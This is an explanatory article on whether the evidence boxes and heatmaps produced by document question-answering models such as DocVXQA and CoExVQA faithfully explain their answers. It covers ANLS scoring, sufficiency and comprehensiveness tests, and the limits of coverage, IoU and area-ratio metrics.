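# Are highlighted evidence regions faithful explanations of document question answering models?

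## What would make a highlighted region a faithful explanation?

Document question answering means answering a written question from the image of a document page, such as a scanned letter, an invoice or a table of expenses. The software receives the page only as pixels. Most systems are now vision-language models, which are neural networks that take in images and text and write text in reply. Some also highlight an evidence region, the part of the page the answer is supposedly based on, with a box, a mask or a heatmap. A reader can then check that region instead of the whole page, but the value of this check depends on how much the model relied on the region to produce its answer, which the reader can't see.

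Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*. Their model, CoExVQA, receives a scanned page and the question "What is the name of the University?" It answers "Vanderbilt University" and draws a box on the page. This box lines up with a second box marking the gold region, the reference location of the true answer. The answer is right, and the model's box is where a person would have looked. Whether the box also explains the answer depends on how the model reached it.

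### From page to answer

The Vanderbilt page comes from DocVQA, the best-known dataset for the task. To build it, Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020), in *DocVQA*, took 12,767 page images from an archive of tobacco, food, drug, fossil fuel and chemical industry documents, most of them from between 1960 and 2000. Remote workers wrote 50,000 questions about these pages and had to copy each answer verbatim from the page. Because of that rule, the answer nearly always exists as text on the page. DocVQA does not record where, but Indrehus and colleagues could locate this gold region automatically by matching the answer to the lines that text-recognition software had read off the page. The average answer is about two words long, on a page of about 180 words.

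The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how a current model gets from the page to those two words. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. A second, much smaller network merges each 2×2 block of vectors into one visual token, in the same format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model takes in the visual tokens and the question and writes the answer one token at a time. Pix2Struct, the older and smaller model on which CoExVQA builds, receives the question only as a header drawn onto the image.

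Each layer mixes the vectors using attention, a set of weights that determine how much each position draws on the others. A vector that initially represented the patch with "Vanderbilt" on it soon includes information from the rest of the page, and the answer doesn't show which patches mattered.

Two metrics measure how well a model answers. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer exactly matches an accepted one. Mathew and colleagues preferred a more lenient metric, average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), because text recognition is never perfect and a single misread letter would otherwise reduce the score for that question to zero. Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, define ANLS using a normalized distance, NL, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions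 that turn the model's answer into the accepted one, divided by the length of the longer string. The question scores 1 − NL if NL is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If there are several accepted answers, the best match counts. ANLS is the average score over all questions.

Two of CoExVQA's mistakes show the effect of the cut-off. For the 1987 publication expenses, the model wrote "10,646" where the page has "10,596". Two of the six characters are wrong, so NL is 0.33 and the answer scores 0.67, although its accuracy is zero. For a total bill amount, it wrote "$1,000.00" where the correct answer is "262.05". Correcting this takes seven edits over nine characters, so NL is 0.78. The cut-off reduces the score to 0 from the 0.22 the answer would otherwise earn for sharing a decimal point and the zero after it. The ANLS over these two questions is 0.33.

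Biten and colleagues justify the threshold by arguing that an answer more than half wrong probably comes from picking the wrong piece of text, while one less than half wrong comes from misreading the right piece. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is lenient with numbers. It gives 10,646 two thirds of a mark, though an accountant would count that answer as wrong. Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues (2026), from the team that introduced DocVQA, use a stricter rule for their newest test in *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains*, where an answer that fails an exact match counts as wrong unless its similarity is above 0.9. They put the best systems at about 98% on the original DocVQA, roughly level with the human ANLS of 0.981 that Mathew and colleagues measured. Both scores ignore location, so a model can get full marks even if its highlight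 is in the margin or missing.

### Where a highlight comes from

Many highlights are computed after the model has answered. The simplest method overlays the attention weights on the page. Gradient methods, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, estimate how strongly the answer's score would respond to a small change at each position. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Much of the appeal of these methods is that they work on a trained model without retraining it.

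It is less clear what the resulting map shows. Readers often take such maps as evidence that the model looked in the right place, but the audit in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that maps with the same name differ in the layer they draw on and the order of averaging, and do not necessarily explain the same thing. In *DocVXQA*, Souibgui, Choi and colleagues (2025) show a last-layer attention map for a question about which cigarette had the tagline "Pleasure to burn since 1913". The model correctly answers "Camel", but the map is noisy. They write that such maps tend to highlight every occurrence of the answer without indicating why the model chose it. A tidy map is not in itself a good sign either. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three families of fairly small models. Masking the top 30% of patches lowered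 accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so attention was relevant to the answers, but how concentrated it was had practically no correlation with whether the answer was correct.

Other models write the region out themselves, as text. Qwen3-VL gives a box as coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the image's resolution. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) uses a typical format, a short record with one field for the answer and one for the coordinates of the box's top-left and bottom-right corners. In this format, the model generates the coordinates as ordinary tokens after the answer, so they cannot have caused it; at best, the same computation produced both. The answer and the box may also disagree. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, found that even the strongest of sixteen models often failed to locate the supporting part of the page. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026),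 in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, call a wrong box beside a right answer "attribution hallucination".

A third option is to have the model produce its answer from the highlighted region. DocVXQA, the model of Souibgui and colleagues, first produces a mask over the page, hides what the mask leaves out, and runs the masked page through the network again to get the answer. CoExVQA predicts a single box and, in its better-performing version, crops the page to that box and writes the answer from the crop. This design is a bottleneck because the part of the model that writes the answer receives only the evidence region. The model at least selects the region before it writes the answer.

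### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A highlighted region is plausible if a person would accept it as the right evidence for the question, and faithful if it is what produced the model's answer. A sensible reader can judge plausibility from the page and the question alone, but judging faithfulness requires information about the model.

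The Vanderbilt box is plausible, and it is also faithful if the model did get the name from those pixels. But a box can easily have one property without the other.

Another question given to CoExVQA is about the name in the "letter drop". The accepted answer, at the top of the page, is "PHILIP MORRIS U.S.A.", but the model put its box on a different line and answered "Virginia Slims Superslims Consumer Testi". The broken-off last word looks very much like the edge of a crop. If the model read that line and copied it out, the box is faithful because it shows where the answer came from, but it is not plausible because the line doesn't answer the question. Indrehus and colleagues remark that the location looks plausible, and at a glance it may, but a reader who checks it against the question has to reject it as evidence. The box is still arguably a more useful explanation than the Vanderbilt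 one because it shows the reader what went wrong, yet a score that compares it with the gold region will mark it down.

The reverse case requires a question that a model can answer without the page, such as "What does AMA stand for?" from DocVQA. Suppose a model answers "American Medical Association" from its training, then gives the coordinates of the line where the full name appears. The box is plausible but unfaithful, because the model would have given the same answer had the line been blank. Attention maps can mislead in a related way. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deep layers of several models focused on the right evidence, yet the models often still answered wrongly. A heatmap of that attention would look convincing but would not explain the wrong answer.

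A region can also fail on both counts, as when a heatmap highlights an empty margin while the answer comes from a table in the middle of the page. *AnswerMap* (2026), which introduces a method for mapping the parts of an image that a model relies on, cites earlier work reporting that this happens with attention, much of which lands on positions that the answer does not need.

Correctness is separate from both faithfulness and plausibility. In the "10,646" example, the box was in the right place but the model misread the digits, so the region may well have been both faithful and plausible even though the answer was wrong. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, which covers questions about photographs, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) record, regardless of whether the answer is correct, whether it depends on the relevant objects. They expect some well-grounded answers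 to be wrong.

Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, and most evaluations of the explanations that language models give for their own answers measure it, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024). Mistaking one for the other is dangerous. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that where an explanation carries legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. An implausible highlighted region would at least make the reader suspicious.

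### Keeping the region and removing it

Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they rely on proxies, which have their own assumptions and can disagree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. To test a region, researchers most commonly change the page and ask the model the same question again. The region is sufficient if the model can still produce its original answer when only the region remains, and necessary if the answer changes when the region is removed.

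Reich and colleagues give both as differences in probability. Let p(all) be the probability that the model assigns to its own answer when it has the whole image, p(region) the probability of that same answer when it has only the relevant part, and p(rest) the probability when it has everything else. Then

sufficiency = p(all) − p(region)

comprehensiveness = p(all) − p(rest)

where comprehensiveness is the necessity side. The first should be low and the second high. In their work the relevant part is a set of annotated objects, but the subtraction works equally well for a highlighted box. Suppose a model gives "Vanderbilt University" a probability of 0.90 on the full page, 0.88 on the box alone and 0.15 on the page with the box erased. Sufficiency is 0.02 and comprehensiveness 0.75, which is what one would hope to see. For the model that knew about the American Medical Association beforehand,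 all three probabilities might be near 0.90. Its box would pass the first test and fail the second. Reich and colleagues found many questions with this pattern, which is also what a model that ignores the image altogether would produce, and they therefore require both properties on the same question.

Both tests compare the model's new answer with its original answer, whether or not the original was correct. If CoExVQA got its wrong answer by copying the Virginia Slims line, it should give the same answer when shown only that line and a different one when the line is erased. A region can therefore pass both tests even if it is the wrong place to find the correct answer.

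Necessity is the harder of the two to test. If the page states the same fact twice, erasing one copy may change nothing even though the model had used it. Erasing any part of an image can also change a model's answer, so the result means little without a control. The *AnswerMap* experiments used random regions as a control. On questions about text in photographs, greying out the eighth of the image that an attention map ranked highest changed 19% of a model's correct answers. The figure was 37% for a gradient-based map and 8% for a random region of the same size. This suggests that the attention map picked out something that mattered, but the model still gave most of its correct answers without it.

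Indrehus and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't involve masking. When CoExVQA answers correctly, its boxes are smaller and cover more of the gold region (70% on average) than when it answers incorrectly (13%). They conclude that the boxes are faithful to the model's decision process and are not arbitrary selections.

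## How do models that answer from a highlighted region work?

Indrehus and colleagues can argue this way because CoExVQA is supposed to answer from the box alone. How far that holds depends on how the model chooses the box and how it then uses it. The design follows DocVXQA, which Souibgui and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. One researcher, Changkyu Choi, worked on both. Both models run a network already trained on document questions twice, first on the whole page to choose a region and then on that region to answer.

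### The network underneath

DocVXQA and CoExVQA both start from Pix2Struct, which has an encoder that turns image patches into vectors and a decoder that writes text from them. In *Pix2Struct*, Lee, Joshi and colleagues (2022) first trained the model on 80 million screenshots of web pages to write a simplified version of each page's HTML, including words they had blanked out of the screenshot. They then trained it further on DocVQA. The model has a base version with 282 million parameters and a large version with 1.3 billion. DocVXQA and the main version of CoExVQA use the base version.

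Pix2Struct cuts a page into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The user sets the maximum number of patches, and the software scales the page up or down, keeping its proportions, to use as many as that limit allows. Lee and colleagues found that DocVQA scores rose with resolution and levelled off only at about 4,096 patches, or a million pixels.

DocVXQA uses 1,024 patches and CoExVQA uses 512. At 512 patches, a letter-size page shrinks to roughly 320 by 410 pixels, and a line of ten-point type is about five pixels tall, too small for most people to read. All of CoExVQA's scores may therefore include errors that come from small print and are unrelated to explanations.

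### A relevance map borrowed from a search model

DocVQA has no annotation of which parts of a page bear on a question. Both teams therefore took a rough indication from another model, ColPali, which searches collections of scanned pages. Faysse, Sibille and colleagues (2024), in *ColPali*, trained it on 118,695 pairs of a query and a page. It computes one vector for each token of the query and one for each of 1,024 patches of the page, and scores the page as

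page score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

where qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query token and dⱼ the vector of the j-th patch. The product is large when the two vectors are similar, so each token adds its best match anywhere on the page. A relevance map comes from the same numbers. For each patch, one keeps its best match with any token of the question:

relevance of patch j = maxᵢ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

For a question about which hour of the day had the highest electricity generation, the token for "hour" matched the words "hourly" and "hours" on the page, as well as a chart axis that listed the hours.

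ColPali was trained only to choose the right page, so how well such a map picks out the right place within a page is an open question. Georgiou (2025), in *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation*, tested this with a later model of the same family. He averaged the patch scores over each block of text found by recognition software. The blocks selected this way had an intersection over union (IoU, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover) of at least 0.5 with the annotated evidence in 59.7% of cases. He estimated that choosing a block at random would succeed in about 6.7%.

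The maps that Indrehus and colleagues used for CoExVQA look weaker. They came from ColSmol-500M, a small model related to ColPali. The top-scoring 30% of patches contained 42% of the gold region on average, where a random map would contain about 30%. The team then cleaned the maps by lowering the scores of patches with little contrast and setting the outer 7% of the page to zero, which raised the figure to 78%. Neither step uses the question, so much of the cleaned map's usefulness comes from avoiding blank paper. Georgiou's method has the same advantage, since it considers only places with text.

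The map also comes from a different model than the one that answers. A highlight trained to resemble it will tend to fall where a search engine finds a match with the question. That may well make the highlight more plausible, but it is no evidence about what Pix2Struct needs for its answer. Indrehus and colleagues also had a map from Pix2Struct's own attention. It nearly always included the answer, but they preferred ColSmol's map because it better balanced including the answer with leaving other things out.

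### DocVXQA: a mask over the page

DocVXQA first runs the page and question through Pix2Struct's encoder and decoder. A small added network, the mask head, takes the encoder's vectors, the decoder's attention weights and the position of each patch, and computes a score between 0 and 1 for every patch. Multiplying the page by these scores leaves some patches visible and fades out the others. Pix2Struct then answers the same question from the masked page in a second run. Souibgui and colleagues froze the decoder's weights and trained the encoder, the mask head and the final layer that produces the text. The first run matters for faithfulness because the network has already processed the full page, as if to answer the question, before the mask head scores the patches.

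They derive the training objective from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is needed to predict something else. It relies on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. If X is the page, M the mask, X⊙M the masked page and Y the correct answer, the aim is to

minimise β · I(X; X⊙M) − I(X⊙M; Y)

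The first term is large when the mask keeps much of the page, and the second is large when the kept part determines the answer. The constant β sets how much information about the answer the model should give up for a smaller region.

Neither quantity is easy to compute for images, so DocVXQA approximates both. For the second term there is a short derivation. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the masked page minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

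I(X⊙M; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X⊙M)

H(Y) does not depend on the mask, so maximizing the whole expression means minimizing the remaining uncertainty. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, approximates this uncertainty. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so the loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

In DocVXQA's training objective, Y is the annotated answer, whereas a sufficiency test of faithfulness uses the model's own answer. Training therefore favours masks from which the right answer can be read. If the unmasked model would have made a mistake, the objective doesn't require the mask to show why.

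The first term, the mutual information between the page and the masked page, was harder. Souibgui and colleagues tried to estimate it directly but did not get the results they had hoped for, so they replaced it with two simpler penalties, one on the sum of all the mask's values and one on the differences between neighbouring patches. The first makes the mask small, and the second makes it smooth, so that it forms a few solid regions instead of scattered dots. This is a reasonable substitute, but it measures the highlighted area instead of the information in it, so highlighting a patch of empty margin adds as much to the penalty as highlighting a patch full of figures.

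With only these two parts of the objective, the mask shrank to 2% of the page and narrowed to the answer itself. Souibgui and colleagues considered this a failure, partly because they wanted the highlight to include the words that show what the answer refers to. In their example, the question is "What is the total amount?" and the answer is "$180,000". If the mask leaves a single number visible, the model will give that number as its answer, and the reader cannot tell whether it is the total.

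The third part of the loss supplies this context by pulling the mask towards ColPali's relevance map. With the weights they chose, the full loss is

loss = answer loss + 5 · size and smoothness loss + 0.5 · mean squared difference from the ColPali map

They tested the parts by adding them one at a time. Trained on the answer loss alone, the model left the entire page visible and reached an ANLS of 0.65 on DocVQA. Adding the size penalty cut the page share (the highlighted fraction of the page) to 0.02 and ANLS to 0.36. Adding the ColPali term raised the page share to 0.23 and ANLS to 0.54. So the ColPali term, which does not come from the bottleneck principle, made the model usable by letting through more than ten times as much of the page.

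Souibgui and colleagues also masked pages using only the ColPali map that guided the learned mask, and passed them to Pix2Struct. On DocVQA, DocVXQA's learned mask gave a higher ANLS than ColPali's map (0.54 against 0.50), with the same accuracy (0.38) and page share (0.23). ColPali had some advantage here because it received the answer along with the question. On PFL-DocVQA, a dataset about six times as large and designed for privacy research, the learned mask did far better, at 0.66 against 0.39.

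The raw mask is often ragged and can include large stretches of blank paper, so DocVXQA tidies it. It drops every patch whose contrast is below a fixed value, draws a rectangle around each connected group of the remaining patches, and keeps the three highest-scoring rectangles. When the model is tested, the second run uses this tidied mask, so the network receives the same region that is shown to the reader. Increasing the number of rectangles from one to a hundred raises ANLS from 0.52 to 0.60 but leaves 40% of the page visible.

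### CoExVQA: a heatmap and then a box

DocVXQA uses a single mask to show both what is relevant to the question and where the answer is. CoExVQA, by Indrehus and colleagues, separates the two. It first computes a heatmap of relevance to the question, then uses the heatmap to predict one box around the answer, and finally writes the answer from the box.

One of their examples is the question "What is the Net Pound Infeed?", for a page on which the correct answer is "893". Pix2Struct's encoder turns the page, with the question as its header, into 512 vectors. Writing x for the page and q for the question:

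E = Enc(x, q)

An added network, the question projector P_Q, then computes a heatmap H with one value per patch, and the function σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1:

H = σ(P_Q(E, q))

On this page the heatmap is strongest close to the number. The next step, feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), uses the heatmap to adjust the vectors:

E′ = E ⊙ (1 + s(H)) + t(H)

Here s and t are two small networks that convert the heat of a patch into multipliers and offsets for the numbers in its vector. Even when a patch has no heat, the next part of the model still receives its changed vector. Indrehus and colleagues acknowledge that this step is not a strict bottleneck, so the heatmap influences the choice of box but does not limit it.

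A second added network, the answer projector P_A, reduces the adjusted vectors to four numbers, which give the centre, width and height of the box as fractions of the page:

b = P_A(E′, q)

For the infeed question, the box contains the number and a fair amount of the page around it. The model crops the page to the box, enlarges the crop to the size of a full page, and runs it through the encoder again with the question. The decoder then writes the answer:

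answer = Dec(Enc(crop(x, b), q), q)

It writes "893". In a second version of the model, everything outside the box is blank and the page keeps its size.

The second pass through the encoder roughly doubles the running time, but it removes information about the rest of the page that the first pass mixes into the vectors inside the box. Hiding the vectors outside the box would not remove this information, so the model encodes the crop from scratch.

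Indrehus and colleagues compared ways of restricting the model to a region by giving it the gold region in place of its own prediction. Two methods that kept the original vectors and hid those outside the region reached ANLS scores of 0.33 and 0.38. Blanking out the rest of the page and encoding it again gave 0.54, and cropping gave 0.87. Cropping probably scored higher than blanking because of text size, since both inputs contain the same words. On a blanked page, a two-word answer occupies only a few of the 512 patches, in letters about five pixels tall, while a crop uses all 512.

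### Training the heatmap and the box

CoExVQA trains on three kinds of target together. One is the cleaned ColSmol map, which the heatmap is trained to match using mean squared error. This training seems to improve the predicted boxes very little. In a test of the FiLM step without answer generation, the boxes covered an average of 14.4% of the gold region when the heatmap had no target and 15.6% when the target had its full weight. Intermediate weights gave results both above and below 14.4%.

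The box's target is the gold region, and its loss has three parts:

- An overlap loss, 1 − GIoU. Ordinary IoU is zero for all boxes that miss the target, however near or far they are, so it gives training no direction. Generalised IoU subtracts a penalty for the empty space in the smallest rectangle that encloses both boxes, which shrinks as they approach each other.
- A centre loss, which is the distance between the centres of the two boxes.
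- An area loss, (√(predicted area ÷ gold area) − 1)². A box with four times the gold area costs 1, and one with a quarter of the gold area costs 0.25.

The best cropping model on DocVQA weights the overlap, centre and size losses at 2.5, 2.0 and 0.02. A box that contains the gold region but has four times its area therefore adds about 1.9 to the loss for imperfect overlap and only 0.02 for its size. A box that misses the gold region adds at least 2.5 for the lack of overlap, plus a centre loss that grows with the distance. A somewhat larger box is therefore safer when the exact location is uncertain, which may help to explain why the model's boxes are usually much bigger than the answer.

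The last target is the text of the answer, again with a cross-entropy loss. The complete objective is

loss = heatmap loss + box loss + λ · answer loss

and training has two stages. During the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), λ rises steadily from 0 to its final value, which is 0.25 in the best model. After that it stays there. The delay gives the model time to find roughly the right place before it learns to write answers from it. Without it, the decoder would spend its early training on crops that do not contain the answer, and the only way to lower the loss on such a crop is to guess. The delay reduces this problem but can't remove it, because some boxes still miss in the second stage and the loss still asks for the correct answer.

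### What the restriction costs

The table gives the results as Indrehus and colleagues report them. Pix2Struct receives the whole page, and the others answer from their region.

| Model | Patches | DocVQA accuracy | DocVQA ANLS | PFL-DocVQA accuracy | PFL-DocVQA ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | 4,096 | – | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| DocVXQA | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| CoExVQA, masked | 512 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
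| CoExVQA, cropped | 512 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

At face value, the cropping version of CoExVQA loses 34 ANLS points on DocVQA and 14 on PFL-DocVQA in exchange for its explanations. DocVXQA loses 23 and 26 points, respectively.

The DocVQA figures overstate how much accuracy is lost by answering from a highlighted region. The score of 0.77 matches what Lee and colleagues measured for the large Pix2Struct, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Their base version, which CoExVQA builds on, reached 0.72 with 4,096 patches. Souibgui and colleagues measured only 0.68 for their own unmasked Pix2Struct, which puts the loss for DocVXQA at 14 points. The comparison also doesn't include Pix2Struct run on whole pages at 512 patches, so we cannot tell how much of CoExVQA's loss comes from answering from a box and how much comes from working at an eighth of the resolution. In one respect the comparison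 favours CoExVQA, because its 0.43 is an average over only the 4,955 validation questions for which automatic matching found a gold region. This leaves out the 7% for which matching failed, often because the page was barely legible.

Souibgui and colleagues also ran their trained DocVXQA model on unmasked pages, which shows how much of the loss in ANLS occurs without masking. On PFL-DocVQA, the original Pix2Struct scored 0.92, while the retrained model scored 0.79 on the full page and 0.66 on the masked page, so half of the loss was already present on the full page. The retrained model also scored lower than the original on full pages from DocVQA, though the drop was smaller. They attribute that drop to the difficulty of training one network on both masked and clear images.

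CoExVQA has trouble mostly with locating the answer. The cropping version scores 0.87 when given the gold region, higher than Pix2Struct scores with the whole page, but 0.43 when it uses its own predicted boxes. A model can therefore answer from a small region without losing accuracy, provided the region is the right one. Much of the gain from cropping comes from magnification. Enlarging the answer projector did not consistently help. Replacing the backbone with the large Pix2Struct raised ANLS on DocVQA to 0.48, still below DocVXQA.

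DocVXQA's lead on DocVQA is also partly due to how much of the page it shows. Its mask leaves 23% of the page visible, whereas Indrehus and colleagues put CoExVQA's boxes at under 3%. When Souibgui and colleagues trained DocVXQA without the ColPali term, its masks left 2% visible and it scored an ANLS of 0.36, below CoExVQA's 0.43, while using twice as many patches.

It is less clear why CoExVQA does so much better on PFL-DocVQA. Indrehus and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between explanation and performance improves with dataset size, and PFL-DocVQA is larger than DocVQA. But they also trained the version with the large backbone on a random fifth of PFL-DocVQA, which is only slightly more data than DocVQA has, and it reached an ANLS of 0.75, against 0.48 on DocVQA. Most of the difference must therefore come from the pages and questions themselves, which are also easier for Pix2Struct.

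### Larger models

All of these scores are far below the roughly 98% on DocVQA that Llabrés and colleagues report for the best general models of 2026. Pix2Struct dates from 2022, and even its large version is small by current standards. CoExVQA is useful for studying explanations, but it gets most DocVQA questions wrong, which makes it unsuitable for practical work such as processing invoices.

The same idea does work with a somewhat stronger model and no training. *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas, 2025) describes a procedure called EaGERS and tests it with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. The model first describes in words where the answer is on the page. The procedure divides the page into 50 cells, and three other networks compare each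 cell with the description and vote on the most similar ones. EaGERS then keeps 30% of the cells, paints the rest black and asks the model the question again, without the description.

With a 15% margin around the visible cells, the model's ANLS on DocVQA was 83.3 out of 100, compared with 82.9 when given the whole page. Exact matches rose from 71.2% to 74.5%. Without the margin, ANLS fell to 77.9, probably because some answers crossed the border between two cells. Each question took 17.5 seconds, compared with 7.2 for the model alone.

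Restricting the view did not hurt this model's performance, but the restriction was mild. Almost a third of the page stays visible, plus the margins, and Hormazábal and colleagues did not check the visible cells against gold regions. A reader verifying a two-word answer would still have to search for it. *DocVAL*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a different method to try to get precise locations from compact models. A large model writes out its spatial reasoning step by step, and the compact model learns from these examples both to answer and to locate the answer on the page.

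## How are coverage and compactness calculated, and what do they miss?

Indrehus and colleagues compare each of CoExVQA's boxes with the gold region using three scores: coverage, IoU and the area ratio (AR). Souibgui and colleagues measure DocVXQA's masks by page share. Let B be the highlighted region and G the gold region, with bars for area, ∩ for the overlap of two regions and ∪ for everything they jointly occupy. Then

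coverage = |B ∩ G| ÷ |G|

IoU = |B ∩ G| ÷ |B ∪ G|

AR = |B| ÷ |G|

page share = |B| ÷ |page|

Coverage is the fraction of the gold region that lies inside the highlight. Two metrics, AR and page share, measure compactness, and lower values mean a smaller highlight. IoU combines location and size in one number.

None of these formulas uses the model's answer or any step of its computation, so a person who drew the same box by hand would get the same scores. The three scores that use the gold region therefore measure agreement with an annotation of where the answer is, which is close to plausibility.

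### Three highlights on one page

On a page of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a short number in a table might have a gold region 100 pixels wide and 20 high, an area of 2,000 pixels.

| Highlight | Coverage | IoU | AR | Page share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box of 300 by 100 pixels that contains the gold region | 1 | 0.067 | 15 | 3% |
| Box of 100 by 20 pixels, half its width too far to the right | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.2% |
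| The whole page | 1 | 0.002 | 500 | 100% |

The large box contains 30,000 pixels, including all 2,000 in the gold region, so its IoU is 2,000 ÷ 30,000, or about 0.07. The misplaced box shares 1,000 pixels with the gold region, and together they occupy 3,000, so its IoU is 1,000 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.33.

Most readers would prefer the large box because it shows the whole answer and, at 3% of the page, is quick to check. The misplaced box cuts the answer in half, so a reader might see "000" where the page has "$180,000". Yet the misplaced box has five times the IoU, an AR of exactly 1 and a lower page share.

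The large box scores higher than the misplaced one on coverage, but highlighting the whole page earns the same perfect score as the large box. AR depends only on the two areas, so a box of the right size in the wrong corner of the page also has an AR of 1. Page share is lowest for a single-pixel highlight, wherever it is.

One therefore needs at least two numbers, one for how much of the answer the highlight includes and one for its size. For a single question, coverage C and AR together determine the IoU. If one divides all areas by that of the gold region, the overlap becomes C and the union becomes AR + 1 − C, so

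IoU = C ÷ (1 + AR − C)

Coverage and compactness can't be worked out from IoU alone. The misplaced box has an IoU of 0.33, but so does a box that contains the entire gold region and is three times its size.

A region that contains half the answer also gets half the coverage score, although legibility isn't proportional to area. Half a number is usually useless or misleading, but when one of CoExVQA's boxes cut off the top of the handwritten name "Chris", the decoder still read it correctly.

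### Thin lines and pass marks

Text makes IoU especially sensitive to small vertical errors. *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* (2026), which deals with similarly long, thin shapes in electron diffraction images, gives a formula for two equal strips of width w, one of which is displaced across its width by a distance δ:

IoU = (w − δ) ÷ (w + δ)

If the correct box covers a line of text 100 pixels wide and 20 pixels high, a box of the same size placed 10 pixels too low has an IoU of 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. A box placed 10 pixels too far left or right has an IoU of 90 ÷ 110, or 0.82. A box 20 pixels too low is on the next line and scores zero, the same as a box at the other end of the page.

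With 512 patches, CoExVQA's encoder would divide this page into a grid of about 22 by 22 patches, each about 45 pixels across. The gold region would be less than half a patch high, and an error of a quarter of a patch would reduce the IoU by about two thirds. This low resolution may partly explain why CoExVQA's average IoU on DocVQA is only 0.06.

Many benchmarks count a box as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, which is usually 0.5 according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025). None of the three highlights in the table would pass. *Chain of Evidence* (2026), which presents a system that gathers evidence from several document images, uses a more lenient rule. It accepts a box if the IoU is at least 0.3 or if the centre of the box lies inside the gold region. Under that rule the misplaced box passes, and so does the large box, or even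 the whole page, if the answer is at its centre.

### Averages of ratios

Indrehus and colleagues calculate each score for every question and then take the mean. Very small gold regions therefore have a large influence on the mean AR. Suppose a model highlights 20,000 pixels for each of ten questions. For nine of them, the answer is an address block of 10,000 pixels, so AR is 2. For the tenth, it is a page number of 100 pixels, so AR is 200. The mean is 21.8, although nine of the ten highlights are only twice as large as the gold region.

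The published results for PFL-DocVQA suggest something like this happens in practice. The cropping version of CoExVQA has a mean coverage of 0.76, a mean AR of 4.92 and a mean IoU of 0.47. If every question had the average coverage and AR, the formula above would give an IoU of only 0.15. IoU cannot exceed 1 ÷ AR when the box is larger than the gold region, so for the mean to reach 0.47, many boxes must be less than about twice the size of their gold regions. A minority with very high ratios must be pulling the mean AR up, so a median would describe the typical box better.

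Another option is to pool the questions by adding up their areas before dividing. The survey lists this as an alternative to averaging, and *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* uses it for its main IoU score. In the ten-question example, pooling gives an AR of 200,000 ÷ 90,100, or 2.2. But the page number then contributes so little that the model could miss it completely without visibly changing the pooled coverage.

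Mean coverage is easier to interpret because each value lies between 0 and 1, but it still doesn't show how the values are distributed. CoExVQA's mean coverage on DocVQA is 0.37. The box might contain the entire answer for 37% of questions and miss it for the rest, in which case the model would be useful. But every box might instead cut off most of the answer, which would make the model nearly useless.

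### Where the gold regions come from

Coverage, IoU and AR are only as good as the gold regions, which for CoExVQA come from an automatic procedure. Text-recognition software, Amazon Textract, first returns every line on the page with a box around it. The program then removes differences in capitals and punctuation and looks for a line that fits the accepted answer, trying these rules in order:

1. The line is the same as the answer.
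2. The digits in the line are the same as the digits in the answer.
3. The line contains the answer.
4. The line contains the answer's digits.
5. The line is at least 82% similar to the answer.
6. The line's digits are at least 95% similar to the answer's.

The program takes the first line that fits and enlarges its box by 10% horizontally and 15% vertically. If no line fits, a second program, PaddleOCR, reads the page and the search starts again. If that also fails, Indrehus and colleagues drop the question.

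The search uses the answer but not the question, so if the same text appears in several places, it can't identify which one the question is about. The digit rules can also match different numbers, since "28.39" and "2,839" both become 2839.

The gold region is also often larger than the answer. For 24% of the validation questions that Textract matched, the line contained the answer or its digits among other text, and the gold region is the entire line. If the answer takes up a fifth of that line, a box that exactly fits the answer has a coverage of at most 0.2. The enlargement also lowers coverage, but by less. If it adds 10% to the width and 15% to the height, the area grows by about a quarter, and a box that exactly fits the printed line has a coverage of 0.79.

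Indrehus and colleagues checked 200 random validation questions by hand. They counted a gold region as correct if it contained the whole answer, and as partial if it cut off some of the answer.

| Source of the gold region | Correct | Partial | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textract | 168 | 0 | 9 |
| PaddleOCR | 2 | 2 | 5 |
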